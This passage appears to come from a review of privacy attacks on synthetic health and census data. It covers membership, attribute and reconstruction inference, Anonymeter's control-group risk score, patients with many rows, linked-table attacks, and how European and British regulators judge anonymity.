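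*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* reports that 13 experts agreed, after three rounds of anonymous scoring, that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0. The last row of the table supports this. At ε = 1, though, the limit has a plainer meaning than any attack-based score.

The panel also warned that most published membership tests use a set of targets in which half are members, whatever the real share is. To correct for this, it recommended a relative F1 score, which compares the attack's F1 with that of an attacker who ignores the synthetic data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "member" answers that are right) and recall (the share of members that the attack finds). With 1% members, the attack above has an F1 of 0.18, an attacker who always answers "member" gets 0.02, and the relative score is 0.17. With 50% members,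 the two F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.67, so the relative score is below zero even though 95% of the attack's "member" answers are right. F1 penalises low recall, but attacks with high precision and low recall are the kind that expose outliers. The panel lets auditors give precision more weight, and those worried about outliers should do so. The panel did not agree on a proposed threshold of 0.2.

### What membership reveals

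Knowing that someone is in a census reveals almost nothing about them, while knowing that they are in a cancer registry reveals a diagnosis. Most datasets lie in between. The consensus framework's example is a vaccine trial open to the general population, where an opponent of vaccination who learned that a neighbour took part could infer that the neighbour is willing to be vaccinated.

Auditors usually draw members and non-members from the same population. If that population is people with HIV, the attacker already knows each person's diagnosis and can learn only something narrower, such as which drug the study gave a person. The common example of a membership attack, in which an attacker discovers that someone has HIV, therefore does not match this experiment.

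The panel simulated both situations with figures for young people in Ottawa. The private dataset held 1,000 of the 2,172 who had HIV. In one version the attacker picked targets from those 2,172, and in the other from all 322,835 young people in the city. Her "member" answers could be right far less often in the second version, largely because a much smaller share of the targets were in the dataset. With a ratio of 20 in both cases, a "member" answer would be right 94% of the time in the first group and 6% in the second. Membership is therefore harder to establish in the second group, where it would reveal that a person has HIV. The wrong answers could still harm people. An employer who acted on the "member" answers in the second group would be mistaken about 16 people out of 17, and nearly all of those 16 would never have had HIV.

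### From membership to attributes and whole rows

An attacker may want to learn more than whether a patient's record is in the dataset. In *attribute inference*, she knows part of the patient's row and guesses a sensitive value, such as the diagnosis. In *reconstruction*, she tries to produce the row itself. Salem and colleagues collected and extended the proofs that connect these attacks.

Every attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage. Suppose an attack guesses smoking status correctly for 70% of members and 60% of non-members, an advantage of 0.10. Someone who knows a patient's whole row can hide the smoking column, run the attack, and answer "member" if the guess is right. This gives a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.60, so the advantage is again 0.10. If no membership attack works on a release, then no attribute attack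 can do better for members than for non-members.

In the other direction, the proof loses a factor of m, the number of values the attribute can take. The attacker fills in a value at random and runs a membership attack on the completed row. She picks the true value one time in m, so a membership advantage of 0.5 becomes an advantage of 0.01 in inferring a diagnosis with 50 possible codes.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes the more obvious strategy of testing every candidate value. Suppose an attacker knows that a patient is a member, wants to learn which of 50 codes is in the patient's record, and has an attack with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. If the attack treats rows with a wrong code like non-members, it flags the true code 20% of the time and, on average, 0.49 of the 49 wrong ones, so about 29% of flagged codes are right.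 For a yes-or-no attribute, about 95% of flagged values are right.

For whole rows, the factor in the proof is the number of possible rows. With 17 columns of ten values each, that factor is 10¹⁷, so the guarantee is worthless in practice. Domingo-Ferrer compares the search to guessing a cryptographic key, which is infeasible once a row contains 64 bits of information.

Some implications fail altogether. Salem and colleagues prove this with artificial constructions, but simple hospital statistics show the same thing.

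| Protection against | does not guarantee protection against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference by someone who does not know the other patients | Reconstruction by someone who does | The exact total of all bills hides whether a $5,000 bill is in it, but anyone who knows the other 999 bills can subtract them |
| Reconstruction | Telling apart two datasets that the attacker chose | The exact number of women shows whether the last patient is a woman, and nothing else about her |
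| Telling apart two datasets that the attacker chose | Inferring facts about the population | A noisy count shows that smokers have more lung cancer |

The first failure happens only because the two attackers know different things. Salem and colleagues show that if a release resists a membership attacker who knows every row except the target's, it also resists reconstruction.

Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, found conditions under which membership inference does lead to reconstruction. The attacker designs the data distribution by listing n²/δ candidate records, from which the training data are drawn at random. Here n is the size of the training set and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. She then runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps those it flags. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the list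 has 100 million entries. If the test finds 20% of members with a false positive rate of one in ten billion, she recovers about 200 real training records and very probably no false positives.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the same search would mix those 200 records with a million wrong ones. The required rate is far below what the audits in earlier sections could measure. Levi and Dagan also prove that, for a broad class of problems that includes estimating an average, any method that learns accurately from every possible distribution allows efficient reconstruction on at least one of them. This limits what a designer can promise in general, but it does not show that anybody can reconstruct the hospital's patients, because the attacker did not choose them.

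### A control group of people outside the data

A correct guess that a smoker has lung cancer may reflect only the general pattern among smokers. To separate such guesses from leaks about the person, Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, use held-out people as a control group, as Amin and colleagues later did for text. Their tool, Anonymeter, runs the same attack on the training data and on the control group. The risk is

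$$R=\frac{r_{\text{train}}-r_{\text{control}}}{1-r_{\text{control}}},$$

where each r is the share of correct guesses. If the attack guesses right for 90 of 100 training records and 80 of 100 control records, the general patterns in the data explain 80 successes. The other 10 are half of the 20 by which a perfect attack could have beaten the control result, so R is 0.5. With only 100 guesses on each side, the gap of 10 has a standard error of about 5, and Giomi and colleagues used 2,000 guesses in their experiments.

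A third attack guesses at random. If the main attack does no better, Anonymeter marks the result as invalid instead of reporting zero risk. That happened in 76% of the singling-out tests on one private generator with the Texas hospital data.

Anonymeter applies this comparison to three attacks.

- *Singling out*: the attacker looks for descriptions that fit exactly one synthetic row, such as the largest bill, and bets that they fit exactly one real person.
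- *Linkability*: she has two lists with different columns and matches a person across them if both halves have the same nearest synthetic row.
- *Inference*: she finds the synthetic row nearest to what she knows about the target and copies the missing value from it.

Giomi and colleagues tested the tool on planted copies of training records. Once the attacker knew 10 to 20 columns, the reported risk usually matched the share of copies. The exception was linkability on Adult, which stayed at 20% or less even when most of the released rows were copies. Giomi and colleagues also found low linkability for synthetic data and took it as evidence that synthesis breaks the link between real and synthetic rows. That evidence is weaker, at least for Adult, because the linkability test missed many of the planted copies there.

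R averages over the people attacked, so a few badly exposed patients hardly change it. The tool can target chosen individuals, but one run on one release gives only one guess per person, either right or wrong. The equivalent of the control group for a named patient is a set of releases made without her row, which the privacy game already provides.

### One person, many rows

Giomi and colleagues assume that every record belongs to a different person, but in hospital data a patient with five stays has five rows. Differential privacy for single rows protects her less than the stated ε suggests, because removing her means removing five rows, and each removal can change the probability of a release by a factor of up to e^ε. At ε = 1, the combined factor is up to e⁵, or about 148. An attacker who starts with a 1% belief that she is in the data could then reach 60%, compared with 2.7% if she had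 only one row. Salem and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concern all of a person's data, so the game should include or omit all of a person's rows together.

Attacks on single rows can also miss what a dataset reveals about a person whose data is spread over several linked tables. *Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) gives a constructed example in which customers in the training data have 100 transactions each, customers outside it have one, and the contents of the rows follow the same distribution. Attacks on single rows do no better than guessing, while the paper's attack, which summarises a customer together with all linked rows, reaches an AUC of 0.999.

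That example overstates how much the attacker learns about one person, because the members and the outsiders come from different populations. Leaving out one customer would hardly change the synthetic data, so the attack mostly detects which population the generator learned from. Salem and colleagues prove that in such mixed set-ups an attack's advantage is at most the sum of a part from membership inference and a part from recognising the population.

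The experiments on real databases avoid the problem by splitting one population into members and outsiders. Each training set had 1,000 people. On California census data synthesised by RelDiff, a diffusion model for linked tables, and with no false positives allowed, the best single-row attack identified nobody, while the attack on linked rows identified 15%, about 150 people. With another generator, the linked-row attack identified 7% on the same data and 1% on Airbnb data, and the single-row attacks again identified nobody. The single-row attacks were simple, measuring distance or density in the main table alone, so a stronger one might have closed some of the gap. In the Vector Institute's contest, the winner ignored the linked tables, and contestants who used them did no better.

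### Do these attacks matter in practice?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that researchers overstate the danger. An attacker usually knows only some facts about her target, such as age, job and postcode. If the data cover just a sample of the population, a matching record may belong to somebody else, so the target can deny being in the data. If the data cover everybody, learning that the target is in them reveals nothing new, and the attacker learns a secret value only if everyone who matches the known facts shares it. Few datasets both cover everybody and have matching records that share a secret value, he writes, so defences that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. His one exception is data in which everybody has the same disease.

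Base rates support his argument. If four people in town match what the insurer knows and one of them was in the data, even a perfect test leaves only a 25% chance that it was the target. However, his conditions are those required for certainty, and an insurer can raise a premium on much weaker evidence. His argument is also weaker for outliers than for ordinary patients, because denial fails for a person whom nobody else in town matches, however small the sample. The people exposed by attacks on synthetic tables are often outliers of this kind.

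He also cites a review he co-wrote of attacks on predictive models. None of the attacks was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted. That finding doesn't apply to synthetic tables, where shadow-model attacks did well against the records that Meeus and colleagues selected, though they still took a lot of computation.

In the position paper *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue that anyone who offers synthetic data as private should state which attacker the claim covers and which risks it leaves out, and support it with at least one piece of evidence, such as an attack-based audit or a proven ε. They screened papers from three large machine-learning conferences. At one of them, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data backed their statements about privacy with a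 guarantee or an attack. The screening used automatic rules that detect privacy language, so it measures how often researchers mention privacy more reliably than how often they make a privacy claim.

They accept that synthetic data can reduce exposure without any audit, provided nobody presents that as proof. The two positions are closer than they look, because a hospital can check Domingo-Ferrer's conditions in its own data. It can count how many people share a patient's known facts and ask what membership would reveal. The consensus framework, which Domingo-Ferrer co-authored, also treats membership and attribute disclosure as the most suitable measures, as long as the assumed attacker fits the case.

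### What regulators ask for

Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats an AI model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant. The first is that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data, including by probabilistic means, and the second is that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators judge each case separately and consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used". These likelihoods depend on the starting odds as well as the leak, so a hospital cannot show that they are insignificant by quoting a TPR alone.

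The opinion concerns models, so it would apply to a fitted generator that the hospital shares, and to a synthetic table only by analogy. According to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the organisation must demonstrate anonymity with evidence. *AI development meets GDPR*, a commentary from the law firm Slaughter and May, ties the test to a 2014 opinion on anonymisation by the EDPB's predecessor. The three attacks in Anonymeter come from the 2014 opinion, which the EDPB was considering updating.

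The 2025 anonymisation guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", a competent person without prior knowledge who uses ordinary means, such as public records, to identify someone. That intruder knows much less than the attacker in the linkability game, who starts with the target's complete row. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue that the true positive rate at a low false positive rate suits both the European standard and the ICO's guidance, because it measures how many people an attack identifies with confidence.

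Zhao and colleagues criticize European regulators for rarely requiring an attack-based audit, a description of the assumed attacker or a numerical limit, even though they reject blanket claims of anonymity. A hospital that follows the rules therefore still has to decide which attacker to assume, what starting odds to use and what counts as "insignificant".
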